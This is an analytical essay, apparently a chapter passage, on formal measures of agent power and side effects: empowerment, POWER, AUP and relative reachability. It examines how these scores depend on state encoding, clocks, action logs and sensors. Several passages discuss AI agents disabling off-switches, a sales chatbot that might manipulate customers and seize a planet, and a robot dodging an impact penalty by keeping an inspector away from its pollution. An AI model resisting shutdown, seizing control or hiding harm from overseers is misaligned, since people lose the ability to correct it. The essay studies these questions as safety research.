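There is no general formula for the capacity of a continuous channel, so researchers have to estimate it. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone start from a finite set of action sequences and model the outcome of each as a Gaussian distribution. They draw random points from each distribution and compare the density each point has under its own sequence with its average density over all sequences. If the distributions hardly overlap, an outcome identifies the sequence that produced it, and the mutual information between them is high. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm then gives more weight to the sequences whose outcomes are easiest to tell apart, and repeats the calculation until the estimate settles.

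They tested this on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it in one swing. The agent could choose from five forces, looked three steps ahead, and always moved to the state with the highest empowerment. It swung the pendulum up and balanced it almost as quickly as a controller they had optimized for this task. The same rule kept a simulated bicycle upright from many starting positions. It also made an acrobot (a two-part robot that hangs from a bar and has a motor only at the hip) swing up into a handstand, although one of the available actions was a balancing controller designed for the handstand.

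The physics in these simulations had no noise, so Jung and colleagues added some, which they interpret as the limited resolution of real sensors and motors. They write that the noise level, time horizon and simulation step affect one another, and that they know no better way to set them than trial and error. Too little noise gives every state almost the maximum score, and too much makes all actions look alike. They lengthened the horizon until they saw the effect they wanted. The experiments therefore show that some settings lead to sensible behaviour, but not how often an arbitrary setting would.

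The pendulum experiment used a variance of 0.01 for both angle and angular velocity, so the standard deviation of the angle was 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees. If the program used degrees but kept the variance at 0.01, the noise in the angle would be 57 times smaller. The empowerment of many states would then move towards the maximum for 125 action sequences, 6.97 bits.

Sampling can cause errors as well. With 200 points per cloud, the agent kept the bicycle up from one starting position but let it fall from the mirror image of that position. With more points it succeeded from both.

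Jung and colleagues also compared their agent with RMAX, a learning algorithm that explores until it has seen every part of a grid. RMAX needed 23 practice episodes to learn to balance the pendulum on a grid of size 25 and 165 on a grid of size 100. The empowerment agent needed three, although its final performance on the external task was somewhat worse. The comparison doesn't show how much of this speed came from empowerment, because the agent also learned its model with a different method, one that assumes nearby states behave alike. It does show that this assumption can reduce the practice needed, since a learner that treats cells as unrelated has to visit each one.

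Jung and colleagues still had to choose a finite list of actions. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) remove this restriction in *Efficient Empowerment*. They assume that outcomes are Gaussian and pass the mean and variance of the action through a neural network, which gives the average outcome distribution without sampling. They tested only a pendulum, and they too found that empowerment was highest when it stood upright.

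### Linear models and water-filling

A faster method treats the effect of the actions as approximately linear. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, by Shah, Polani and colleagues, makes every ingredient explicit. A matrix F describes how small changes to the action sequence change the final state, compared with taking no action. A sensor matrix C selects the parts of the final state that count. Observation noise with covariance Σ_z limits the capacity, and the total variance of the actions may not exceed P. Empowerment is then approximately

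max over Σ_u of ½ ln( |C F Σ_u Fᵀ Cᵀ + Σ_z| / |Σ_z| ),

in natural units, where Σ_u is the covariance of the actions and the bars denote determinants. The calculation splits the channel into independent directions, each with its own strength. The agent puts its variance into the strongest direction until the next strongest gives the same return, then divides the rest between them, and so on. Engineers call this water-filling.

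If an invertible matrix G converts the readings to new units, C becomes GC. If the noise covariance Σ_z also becomes GΣ_zGᵀ, both determinants in the formula gain a factor of |G|², which cancels, so empowerment does not change. But if the modeller leaves Σ_z unchanged, the ranking of states can reverse. For example, suppose an agent at x can influence one direction with strength 2, an agent at y can influence two directions with strength 1 each, and the noise has variance 1 in each direction. With P = 1, x has 1.16 bits of empowerment and y has 0.58. If the readings are ten times larger and the noise variance is still 1, x has 4.32 bits and y has 5.67.

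Raising the power limit from 1 to 100 has exactly the same effect. Salge and colleagues found such a reversal in the pendulum. At high power, empowerment gains a new peak around the position where the pendulum hangs straight down, and an agent that seeks empowerment leaves it hanging there. They attribute this to the strength of the motor, which can move the pendulum anywhere from the bottom without first building up a swing. This explanation makes sense if P describes a real motor. But they chose a power limit because it makes the problem solvable, and they note that a fixed range of forces would suit a robot arm better.

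Shah and colleagues apply the method to several agents at once by treating the other agents' actions as extra noise. This noise passes through the same sensor matrix, so it changes units automatically, and the modeller has to convert only the observation noise. In one experiment, an elastic cord joined the tips of two pendulums, and each agent sought control over its own angle. A pendulum with a much stronger motor tended to stand upright and hold the other back, but when the motors were similar, both could stand up together. In another, a simulated flock of 125 agents, each sensing only its own heading, split into two streams moving in opposite directions, whereas without empowerment the flock converged on one heading. Shah and colleagues expect other sensors to produce different patterns.

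Their version measures sensitivity around the path that results from doing nothing. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) lets the average action vary too, because a different plan can lead to places where the agent's actions have more effect. The method still requires a noise covariance.

### Dropping the noise

Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, avoid adding noise by redefining empowerment for deterministic agents as the maximum differential entropy of the final state. This equals the logarithm of the volume the agent can reach, because a uniform distribution has the most entropy. They justify this by starting from a system whose Gaussian noise has the same variance in every state. Its capacity is the entropy of the outcome minus the entropy of the noise. They argue that dropping the noise term leaves the ranking of states unchanged because that term is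 the same everywhere. This is accurate only when the noise is very small, because noise also spreads out the outcomes.

The new definition is not invariant, as empowerment is, because the term it discards changes with the coordinates. The two carts have 0 and 1 bits if the modeller uses energy, and 0 and −0.45 bits if the modeller uses speed. The argument for dropping the noise works in only one of these descriptions at a time, since noise that is the same at every energy varies with speed.

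The definition also fails when the agent can reach only a few points, or only a line in a plane, because the volume is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. In a plane, the start of the fork and the dead end L would both score minus infinity.

C-STEP uses this score to train robots to navigate safely. It multiplies the ordinary reward for approaching a target by log(cλ), where λ is the volume that the robot can reach without a collision and c is a "safety coefficient". Changing c adds a constant to the logarithm, which can change what the robot learns because the logarithm is a multiplier. The robot gains reward by approaching the target only if λ is greater than 1/c, and it loses reward by approaching in tighter spaces. With a smaller c, the robot therefore needs more room around it to be rewarded for approaching.

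In tests on 100 maps, a simulated drone reached its target 82% of the time without the multiplier. With the multiplier, it succeeded 89% of the time at c = 10, 92% at c = 1 and 99% at c = 0.5. At c = 1 it spent 73% less time within 10 centimetres of an obstacle, but took 18% longer to get past it. These results suggest that reachable volume is a useful safety signal, but the multiplier's effect depends on the unit of volume. Switching from metres to feet multiplies areas by 10.8 and volumes by 35, so c = 0.5 would act like 5.4 in the old units for an area, or about 18 for a volume.

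The definition refers to the full state, which includes velocity, but the program measures only the region covered by the drone's final positions, using 150 sampled flights of one second each. The drone's starting velocity still affects the result, because a fast drone cannot avoid a nearby wall.

### Variance and learned comparisons

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, want an assistant that helps people by increasing their empowerment instead of guessing their goals. They note that counting distinct states is meaningless when states are continuous, so they replace the count with the variance of the final states in a few random simulations. They assume that the noise is weak and the same everywhere. Otherwise, a gust of wind that scatters the outcomes in one place would raise the variance there without giving anyone more control.

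Variance also depends on coordinates. If each cart's outcomes are evenly spread over its range of energies, the energy variances are 0.083 and 0.333. The same outcomes have speed variances of 0.056 and 0.044, so the ranking reverses. Variance also measures distance rather than the number of options. Two destinations 100 metres apart have a variance of 2,500, while ten destinations spaced 1 metre apart have a variance of 8.25, even though an agent choosing among the ten has more than three times as many bits.

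The proxy still worked in the tasks that Du and colleagues chose. In a small grid world where blocks surrounded a simulated person, an assistant that guessed the goal from a long list of candidates succeeded in 50% of trials. Assistants that maximized either a direct estimate of empowerment or the variance succeeded in every trial, though the person took an average of 4.8 steps with the direct estimate and 6.7 with the variance. In a video game about landing a spacecraft, 20 people landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary automatic copilot and 33% of the time with one that also received a reward for variance.

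Du and colleagues tried weights on that reward from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated players and found that 0.001 worked best. With too large a weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered instead of landing. Recording positions in units a tenth of the size would multiply the variance by 100, so a weight of 0.001 would then have the same effect as 0.1 in the old units.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) has the same aim and uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to distinguish states that follow an action from states drawn at random. It proves that the resulting representations estimate a quantity similar to empowerment, and the method scales to the cooperative cooking game Overcooked.

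A perfect comparison of this kind depends on the ratio p(s | a)/p(s), which a smooth change of coordinates leaves unchanged because it multiplies both densities by the same factor. A real network may still learn more easily from one encoding than another. In a noiseless continuous world, the true ratio is infinite at the correct outcome, and a network can represent it only as sharply as its size and training data allow. Training therefore limits the resolution, but this limit is not stated explicitly as a noise level.

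## Adding time or history to the state

A modeller can add a clock to the state, or a log of every button the agent has pressed. Neither changes the roads the agent can take, but the clock advances with every step and the log grows with every press, so the agent can never return to an earlier state.

With a clock, different routes can still lead to the same state. An agent that goes left at once and an agent that waits one step before going left are both "at L, step 2" when the clock reads 2. If the state includes a log instead, the two agents stay in different states forever, and the graph of transitions is a tree, in which only one path leads to each state. An agent with b buttons has b^T possible logs after T steps. With three buttons and ten steps that makes 59,049 logs, even if the agent's actions have no effect on its surroundings.

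### A clock

Suppose the agent at the fork can go left, go right or wait, and has ten steps. The list then has one entry for the start at step 0 and three entries for each later step, or 31 states in all.

Krakovna and colleagues replaced a simple unreachability penalty with relative reachability. The simple penalty is at its maximum of 1 when the agent cannot return to the baseline state. If the state includes the time step and the baseline is the starting state, the penalty is 1 from the first step whatever the agent does, because no later state leads back to step 0. The agent therefore behaves as if there were no penalty.

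Relative reachability with the same baseline distinguishes actions at first. With γᵣ = 1, an agent that waits one step has lost 3 of the 31 states (the start at step 0, and L and R at step 1), and an agent that goes left has lost 21. But the waiting agent keeps losing states, and by step 10 each agent can reach only the state it is in, so both have lost 30.

In the sushi restaurant, the dish on the conveyor belt acts as a clock because it moves one square after every action and the agent cannot send it back. Krakovna and colleagues report that the unreachability penalty with a starting-state baseline stayed at 1 there and did not make the agent interfere with the customer's meal. It passed this test only because the agent just has to leave things alone. With every baseline, it failed another test, in which the agent should avoid pushing a box into a corner. Relative reachability did make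 the agent interfere in the restaurant, since taking the dish off the belt stops the clock, which no agent can do to a real one.

A baseline from the same moment, such as the stepwise one, avoids the problem. At step 1, waiting has no penalty, and going left loses 19 of the 31 states, a penalty of 0.61. With 100 steps the penalty for going left is 0.66, close to the 2/3 from the model without a clock. Some actions have delayed effects, such as putting a vase on a belt that will carry it over the edge. Krakovna and colleagues therefore follow both the state after the action and the baseline forward, with the agent doing nothing, and compare them at each later moment, so the times always match.

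The clock still adds a small penalty for reversible moves. Suppose an agent in the middle of a corridor of five squares steps to the right instead of standing still. Without a clock the penalty is zero, because the agent can step back. With a clock, the agent loses three states, because it can no longer be in the middle at that moment and needs one more step to reach each of the two squares on its left. If the list covers 100 steps and so has 505 entries, the penalty is 3/505, or about 0.006.

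Adding a clock to the state doesn't change empowerment, because all sequences of n actions end at the same clock reading. Its effect on POWER depends on the discount factor. In the fork example, the agent can only go left or right and cannot wait. If the clock stops after the last step and γ is close to 1, only the final state matters, and POWER is still 2/3 at the start and 1/2 at L. With γ = 0.9 and a clock that runs for 1,000 steps, L has a new, independent reward at every step under the IID prior. The values of going left and going right are then each a weighted average of many draws. Both are usually near 1/2, so POWER at the start falls to about 0.54. The air molecules had the same effect in the vase example.

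Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1−γ. This bound also no longer applies when the state includes a clock, because no two states can then each reach the other.

### A log of every action

With a log, the same-moment baseline stops working too. Take the three buttons and ten steps again. The tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3¹⁰ = 88,573 states. An agent that goes left at the first step loses every state whose log begins with "wait", which is 29,524 states, or a third of the list. An agent that goes right loses exactly the same states. In general, with b buttons and T steps left at the root of the tree, the penalty for any first action other than waiting is

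(b^T − 1)/(b^(T+1) − 1) ≈ 1/b.

At the second step the penalty is about 1/9, whether the agent goes left at the fork or presses a dead button at L. At the last step it is 1/88,573. The penalty therefore depends only on when the agent acts.

The AUP penalty has a similar problem under an IID prior. The subtree after each action has the same shape, and its rewards come from the same distribution. With many goals to average over, the penalty is therefore the same for every action except waiting. One step before the end, with γ close to 1, it is about 1/3, the average gap between two uniform draws from [0, 1], whether the action breaks a vase or does no damage.

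If the sensor shows the log, each sequence of n actions produces a different reading. The channel then carries the agent's choices without error, whatever noise there is elsewhere, and n-step empowerment is

n · log₂ b

in every state with at least n steps left. On the open floor described earlier, where an agent has five moves and looks five steps ahead, this is 11.6 bits instead of 5.9. In a one-square cell it is 11.6 bits instead of 0. The dial that the agent could carry everywhere left the differences between places intact, but the log raises every place to the maximum, so there are no differences left.

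A log that the sensor doesn't show has no effect on empowerment. A record that lists only places also gives the agent no empowerment at L, because it reads "L, L, L" whichever buttons the agent presses.

POWER depends on how the tree ends. Turner and colleagues define it for finite lists of states, and a finite tree has to stop somewhere. Suppose the last states are end states, where the agent stays forever. With γ close to 1 and uniform rewards, an agent with T steps left can choose the best of b^T independent draws, so

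POWER = b^T/(b^T + 1).

With two buttons, POWER falls from 0.999 with ten steps left to 4/5 with two, 2/3 with one and 1/2 at the end. States at the same depth have the same POWER.

For POWER to be equal at every depth, the best total reward from each last state onwards would need the same distribution as if the tree continued below it. An endless tree meets this condition because it has the same shape below every state, but it has infinitely many states. An agent with a single button has POWER 1/2 everywhere, since it never has a choice. With two or more buttons and a finite tree, POWER cannot be exactly equal everywhere, but with discounting the differences are small except near the end. The POWER of a state with k steps left differs from the endless tree's value by at most γ^k, which is about 0.005 for γ = 0.9 and k = 50.

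The table compares the fork under the three descriptions, with two buttons, ten steps left at each position and γ close to 1.

| What the state records | Empowerment at the start | Empowerment at L | POWER at the start | POWER at L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 1 bit | 0 bits | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Place and clock | 1 bit | 0 bits | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Place and visible action log | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0.999 | 0.999 |

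### When shutdown stops the log

These results assume that the log keeps growing at L, where the buttons do nothing. If instead the log stops when the agent loses its influence, the tree is lopsided and some of the scores become informative again. (Turner and a critic of his theorems have disagreed about whether a detailed model of the physical world contains a log of the kind that never stops.)

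Suppose an agent has three buttons and ten steps. At the first step the buttons are "wait", "work" and "switch off", and afterwards they are three ordinary buttons. Once the agent is off, nothing more goes into the log. The table shows the situation after the first press, again with γ close to 1. The AUP column gives the change in average reward per step compared with waiting, averaged over the goals.

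| First press | Complete logs still open | Empowerment over nine steps | POWER | AUP change | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 19,683 | 14.3 bits | 0.99995 | 0 | 0 |
| Work | 19,683 | 14.3 bits | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.5 |
| Switch off | 1 | 0 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Empowerment, POWER and AUP all distinguish switching off from working. They still can't distinguish one kind of work from another, because breaking a vase doesn't remove any of the agent's available actions.

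Relative reachability penalizes switching off and working equally, because it counts only what the agent loses compared with waiting, and after either press the agent has lost every log that begins with "wait". If waiting would lead to shutdown, the penalty for preventing the shutdown is close to zero, because the agent loses only the single shutdown log. Krakovna and colleagues found the same weakness without a log, using a baseline in which the agent never acted. Agents disabled their off-switch when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it counted changes in both directions.

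Chess has a lopsided game tree even though it has no shutdown action. If a chess program gives random scores to the positions at the end of its search, a deeper search still beats a shallower one. Branches with more legal moves contain more of these positions, so they are more likely to contain the best random score. The program therefore favors mobility, which happens to be useful in chess. Recording the full history of the game doesn't remove this effect, because some positions still have more legal moves than others. The effect would disappear if the program could also enter illegal moves that the board ignored but the log recorded.

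### Goals over images and goals over button presses

In an example from Alex Turner, whether most goals favour survival depends on whether actions are recorded. An agent watches a black-and-white image of 100 × 100 pixels through a webcam. At each of 50 steps it chooses one pixel to flip. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", and none of its later choices affect the image. After any other first choice it keeps control.

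Suppose a goal assigns a number to each complete sequence of images, which Turner calls an observation history. If the agent dies, only one sequence can follow. If it flips the second pixel instead, it has 49 more choices, each among 10,000 pixels, which give 10,000⁴⁹ = 10¹⁹⁶ sequences. By the counting argument behind the 500-to-1 majorities, at least 10¹⁹⁶ out of every 10¹⁹⁶ + 1 permutations of any such goal make flipping the second pixel at least as good as dying.

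Partial losses of control count as well. Suppose one first move leaves the agent able to flip only two of the pixels, and another leaves it able to flip all of them. The restricted agent has 2⁴⁹, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴, sequences left, and full control offers about 1.8 × 10¹⁸¹ times as many. (Turner gives 10¹⁸², having rounded 2⁴⁹ down to 10¹⁴.)

Now suppose a goal assigns a number to each complete record of images and actions, called an action-observation history. A dead agent still chooses a pixel at each of the remaining 49 steps, and the record includes these choices even though the image no longer changes. There are therefore 10¹⁹⁶ possible records after dying and 10¹⁹⁶ after flipping the second pixel. Pairing them off and swapping the numbers within each pair turns every goal that favours dying into one that favours surviving, and vice versa, so the two options are exactly tied. Turner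 concludes that optimal behaviour for goals of this kind will tend to look like random twitching.

These goals are so permissive because they can reward any behaviour. For example, a goal can give the agent 1 point for each step at which it chooses the button whose name comes first in the alphabet, and 0 otherwise, which makes always choosing that button optimal. A goal over images alone cannot favour one behaviour of a dead agent over another, because all its behaviours produce the same images. The IID prior over state-action pairs had the same flaw on a smaller scale, when two useless buttons at each end of the fork changed the AUP penalty.

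Turner also notes that including the agent's last action in the next observation can turn one kind of goal into the other. If a corner of the webcam's picture displays the last button press, and goals range over everything the webcam shows, the majority of 10¹⁹⁶ to 1 becomes a tie, even though the agent has gained influence only over the display in that corner.

Ordinary reward functions over states lie between these extremes. Turner illustrates them with a 2 × 2 image, where the state shows the time and whether the agent is alive. Because the agent stays in its final state forever, its average reward depends only on that state. Turner counts 16 possible final images for a surviving agent and one for a dead agent, a 16-to-1 majority for survival. The majority is actually 8 to 1, because every step flips exactly one pixel, so the number of black pixels alternates between odd and even and only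 8 of the 16 images are possible at any given step. With goals over whole sequences of images, the majority would be 4⁴⁹ to 1, or about 3 × 10²⁹ to 1.

In 2023 Turner added a note to this work, writing that its narrow technical claims are correct but irrelevant in practice to making AI systems safe, partly because reward functions are not goals. His objection weakens any prediction about trained systems, but the counts don't depend on how training works.

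### Forgetting the past

The most direct fix is to leave the clock and the log out of the state. This works if the remaining state still determines the probabilities of what happens next, as it does at the fork. It fails if, for example, a bus leaves at five o'clock. The modeller then has to keep the clock, or at least a record of whether the bus has gone.

Another repair keeps the log but makes rewards depend only on the current place. Each goal draws one reward for each place and gives it to every log that ends there. The best attainable value is then the same as in the model without a log. The two values match at the last step, and they match at each earlier step because the agent faces the same places with the same probabilities and the same later values. POWER returns to 2/3 at the start of the fork and 1/2 at L. An IID prior on the tree would never produce such a goal. With two buttons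 and ten steps, 512 separate uniform draws would have to be equal at L, and another 512 at R.

The other scores have equivalent repairs. For empowerment, the modeller can hide the log from the sensor. For relative reachability, the modeller can count a place as reachable if the agent can get there, whatever the log contains on arrival.

Ignoring the past rules out some reasonable goals. Someone may want to have kept a promise, or to try every dish on a menu once. Designers may want a goal that depends on whether the agent has ever tampered with its off-switch. One proposal, which Turner passes on from an online discussion, gives a value of 0 to any history where the agent disables the switch, and otherwise the reward of the final state. He considers it a patch, since it rules out one bad action directly and leaves the agent free to manipulate the people who hold the switch. This goal needs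 only one extra entry in the state, recording whether the agent has ever disabled the switch. That entry at most doubles the number of states, while a full log multiplies it at every step.

A modeller who allows all goals over histories could still give simpler goals more weight. Turner doubts that this would restore a general tendency to survive when goals can refer to actions. A goal such as "press button 7 at step 3" is short, as are similar goals for nearly every other button and step, and a dead agent in the pixel example can satisfy it as well as a living one. But a goal that demands one arbitrary series of 50 presses takes about 664 bits to write down, while "finish with a white screen" takes far fewer and requires staying alive. Favouring simple goals therefore shifts weight away from most of the goals that produced the tie. How far this favours survival depends on how many short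 goals concern the image and how many concern the buttons, which in turn depends on the language in which the modeller writes the goals.

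## Letting the agent's sensors define the states

A modeller can choose whether to include a lamp, a clock or a log in the model. Alex Turner has argued that the modeller has no such choice when the agent is a program that somebody builds. The program receives its input in a definite form, such as a camera image or a game screen, and that input is the state. How the designers encode inputs and actions, together with how the world responds, then determines the whole model.

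### An unread blog

The argument began in 2021 in an online thread, *TurnTrout comments on Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (TurnTrout is Turner's username). A commenter, ofer, objected that POWER under an IID prior does not match the ordinary idea of power, because people do not become less powerful right after paying college tuition or getting a vaccine, even though they have lost the option not to. He added that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, all the states an agent could be in at a given moment have the same POWER.

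Turner called this "superficially correct". He answered that his theorems did not cover infinite lists of states or agents that see only part of the world, and that a real planner would probably describe the world in concepts it had learned. But ofer's argument needs only a finite tree, and a trivial addition, a log of the agent's actions, turns an ordinary model into one. His example was a student who writes down every action in a blog that no one reads, and a modeller who includes the blog in the state.

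Turner replied that "really weird modelling choices" will produce weird scores. He granted that POWER depends to some extent on modelling choices, and advised checking that a conclusion holds under all the plausible ones. But ofer argued that the problem arises even without odd choices, because if the state gives the position of every atom, different actions lead to different states without anyone adding a blog. He did grant that POWER may match the ordinary idea of power well in many gridworlds.

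Turner then argued in a short post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, that his results do not need subjective modelling decisions, although he had once thought they did. In his Pac-Man example, a critic could claim that the screen after a ghost catches the player is really 5 googolplex different end states that look alike to us. (A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.) By the counting argument, most goals would then favour dying. Turner answers that this is a claim about the encoding, and implies that the program could receive 5 googolplex different inputs after the player dies and that designers could write reward functions that assign them different rewards. Anyone can check this, and it is false. He accepts that if it were true, optimal agents would tend to run into the ghost.

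By the same check, R in the fork counts as two states if the agent's input differs when the lamp is lit, and as one if it doesn't. The student's blog belongs in the state only if the agent's input includes it.

A commenter named Adam agreed with Turner's conclusion but thought the subjectivity had only moved to the choice of input. Designers could give the Pac-Man program just three inputs, for the start, death and living happily ever after. That model is the fork, in which neither direction is better for a majority of goals. Adam expected practical pressures to narrow the choice, since three inputs are too few for good play and using a blog as input makes the model needlessly complicated. Turner replied that the encoding doesn't have to be unique. To predict how agents will behave, we can take each encoding designers might plausibly supply, with the goals they might give the agent alongside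 it, and work out the result. He found it plausible that the encoding would make little practical difference, but said he was not yet claiming this.

### A chatbot that sells things

In ofer's next example, a chatbot works as a salesperson, and its state is all the text that it and the customer have written so far. If this includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer closes the window, the transcript keeps growing whatever happens, and POWER is the same for every transcript. Turner agreed and saw no problem, because no particular kind of message helps with most goals about transcripts.

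Ofer objected that a very capable chatbot might manipulate the customer, take over other computers and stop anyone from interfering. Turner replied that ofer had switched models of the environment. A model made only of text contains no computers to take over. If the model includes computers and a way to shut the chatbot down, the tree is no longer uniform and POWER no longer equal everywhere.

However, ofer had a different model in mind, and he accepted that his first description had caused the confusion. In his model, a state specifies the position of every atom on an Earth-like planet, and the chatbot's text appears there by magic at each step. Turner thought this changed nothing. If the text appears whatever happens on the planet, no event can expand or restrict the chatbot's ability to produce it, so the chatbot has no power to gain or lose. But ofer thought a chatbot that maximizes payments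 could still do best by seizing control of the planet. Turner answered that this was true of one goal, whereas a claim about power-seeking has to cover most goals.

They also disagreed about whether physics alone produces a log of the agent's actions. According to ofer, a state contains a log whenever we can infer all the past actions from it, even if nobody wrote them down. Deterministic physics that can run backwards meets this condition, except where two actions have exactly the same effect. A security camera that films a robot could also provide such a log. Turner pointed out that the camera stops recording the robot's choices once someone blows the robot up, while the log in ofer's argument keeps recording them. In response, ofer gave the example of a robot locked in a box, which can affect almost nothing, but each of its movements still leaves the atoms in the box in a different arrangement.

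Turner's post contains an answer to the box problem, although he did not use it there. If the box is dark and the robot's input is a camera image, the robot gets the same black image whatever it does. Its empowerment is 0 bits and its POWER is 1/2, the same as at L. The atoms are a problem only if the agent's input records them, and real sensors are far too crude to do that.

By the end, ofer agreed that POWER generally tracks an agent's influence in models where the agent can lose that influence. Turner agreed that in a model with a permanent log, most goals favour no particular kind of action unless we restrict the goals. But ofer thought that adding a log that affects nothing was too small a change to make a general claim about power-seeking fail, and they left that point unresolved.

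### Measures that use the agent's own sensors

Empowerment follows Turner's rule by definition, because it depends only on what the agent's own sensors register. AUP in its original form also relies on sensors. Turner had listed requirements for impact measures, one of which was that they be "representation-agnostic". If an agent describes its perceptions differently but does the same things, with the same effects on the world, it should calculate roughly the same impact. He argued that relative reachability fails this requirement because it needs a sensible list of world states and a way to measure distances between them. In *Towards a New Impact Measure* he proposed AUP with goals defined over the agent's actions and observations, and presented it as meeting the requirement. He has since stopped endorsing the list as a way of grading impact measures.

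Some redescriptions don't affect AUP over observations. Suppose two robots have the same camera, but one predicts its images with a theory about atoms and the other with a theory about furniture. If they make the same predictions, they get the same penalty. Renaming the images doesn't change the penalty either, as long as the goals use the new names too. But the requirement also covers robots that do the same things in the same room with different cameras, and their penalties can differ.

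### A sharper camera

Suppose a robot arm can put a ball on any of 16 spots in a four-by-four grid on a tray, and can do so accurately without a camera. An old camera shows only which quarter of the tray the ball is in, and a new one shows the exact spot. The table gives the scores with each camera. The goals assign each image its own random reward, γ is close to 1, and the penalties include the usual scaling by the agent's total ability.

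| Score | Old camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| POWER | 4/5 | 16/17 |
| Scaled AUP penalty for jamming the arm for good | 3/8 | 15/32 |
| Scaled AUP penalty for blocking half the tray for good | 1/6 | 1/18 |

The arm can do the same things to the ball in both columns. With the new camera, the penalty for jamming the arm is a quarter higher and the penalty for blocking half the tray is two-thirds lower. Turner's rule determines which column applies to each robot, but the columns still disagree. His suggestion that the encoding might matter little in practice fails here for the sizes of the penalties, though jamming the arm still has a higher penalty than blocking half the tray with either camera.

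Better sight sometimes gives an agent new abilities, such as threading a needle. At the fork with the swapped buttons, a light that shows how the coin landed lets the agent control the outcome. The tray example leaves out this benefit so that only the description changes. A sharper camera can also lower POWER, although it can never lower empowerment. If the camera starts to detect the lamp in the draught, POWER at the start of the fork falls from 2/3 to 31/48.

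Designers can therefore change a score without changing what the machine does to its surroundings. If a safety rule capped empowerment at 3 bits, the manufacturer of the tray robot could comply by refitting the old camera. A defender of Turner's rule could reply that the score ought to change, because a robot with goals about images has fewer outcomes to choose between when it gets fewer images. This is correct as a prediction about such a robot, but the robot can still do the same things to the tray with either camera.

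Effects that the agent cannot sense don't count, as with the box that an agent could push but not see, and this could make a penalty useless. Suppose a factory robot can open a valve behind it that releases waste into a river. If its camera images are the same whether the valve is open or shut, its attainable value is also the same for every goal about images, and the AUP penalty is zero. The penalty becomes positive if the robot expects an inspector to notice the waste and switch the robot off. But the penalty then measures the inspector's reaction, not the damage to the river, so the robot could avoid it even with the valve open by keeping the inspector away.

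### Agents with different senses

A person and a machine stand in front of the same control panel. One knob sets a light to any of 8 colours, and another sets a whistle to any of 32 pitches, all too high for people to hear. The person sees the colours and has 3 bits of empowerment. The machine has no colour camera, but its microphone picks up the pitches, so it has 5 bits. Both can turn both knobs and have the same effects on the room. If they swapped senses, the person would have 5 bits and the machine 3. With both senses, either would have 8 bits.

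The first two numbers do not show that the machine has more power over the room. This matters for proposals that compare a person's power with a machine's, or that ask a machine to protect a person's power. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) scores a human's power in a world shared with a robot. It assumes that the human observes the state while acting, and measures how much information the human's actions carry into the whole sequence of states over T steps. This is at most T times the logarithm of the number of available actions.

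If we assume that people see the full state, differences in senses no longer affect the score, but it again depends on which states are listed. Including a log of the person's actions in the state, for example, would again push every score to its upper limit. The sensor matrix in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* leaves the choice to the modeller more openly, since it represents whatever the agent seeks to control and need not correspond to a physical device. Turner's check works on a camera because we can inspect the camera, but we have no comparable way to check a matrix that represents an agent's interests.

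### Where the agent ends

Some researchers think we should accept this kind of relativity. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) discuss agency, a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They start from an existing definition with four conditions: the system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that an observer can settle each condition only after making another choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame. For example, a thermostat stuck at 20° counts as pursuing a goal if "keep the setting at 20°" is a goal, and we need a further principle to exclude goals like that.

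The boundary between agent and environment matters most for power scores. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick that may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. They also cite work by Nan Jiang on learning programs that contain a neural network. We could draw the boundary around the whole network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers, and this choice can change quantities such as the best policy.

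Moving the boundary between agent and environment changes empowerment even when the sensors stay the same. Suppose a robot at the fork has faulty steering. The command "left" always works, but "right" turns the wheels left half the time. If the robot's actions are its commands, the case is the same as the icy fork, and empowerment is 0.322 bits. If the steering counts as part of the agent, so that its actions are the ways the wheels actually turn, each action always leads to the same end, and empowerment is 1 bit. A programmer could defend the first answer by pointing to the line of code that sends the command, but a person, a company or an ant colony has no such line of code.

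Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of frames to later work. They also leave open how to choose a frame. One option they mention is to pick whichever frame best predicts or explains the system's behaviour, an idea they trace to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. That might help decide whether to treat a thermostat as an agent, but it is less useful for comparing a person with a machine, since the frame that best explains one may not suit the other.

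Empowerment scores measured with one sensor can't be converted into scores for another, which makes their relativity harder to accept than that of speed. Someone who knows a car's speed along the road and the speed of a passing train can work out the car's speed as seen from the train. For empowerment, the data-processing inequality guarantees that a coarser sensor never gives a higher score, but it doesn't determine how much lower the score will be. It gives no comparison when neither sensor is a coarser version of the other, as with the colours and the whistle.

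### Which texts count as the same state

Programs that act through a language model read and write text, so under Turner's rule the text is the state. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, instead define empowerment over the hidden state of the environment, to capture what they call the agent's true influence. They do this because many texts can describe the same situation. For example, "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" are different strings for the same square.

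EELMA uses a pretrained language model to turn each text into a short list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Two other networks then learn to predict which later texts follow from the current one, with and without knowledge of the agent's action. The average gain in prediction from knowing the action is an estimate of effective empowerment, not potential empowerment.

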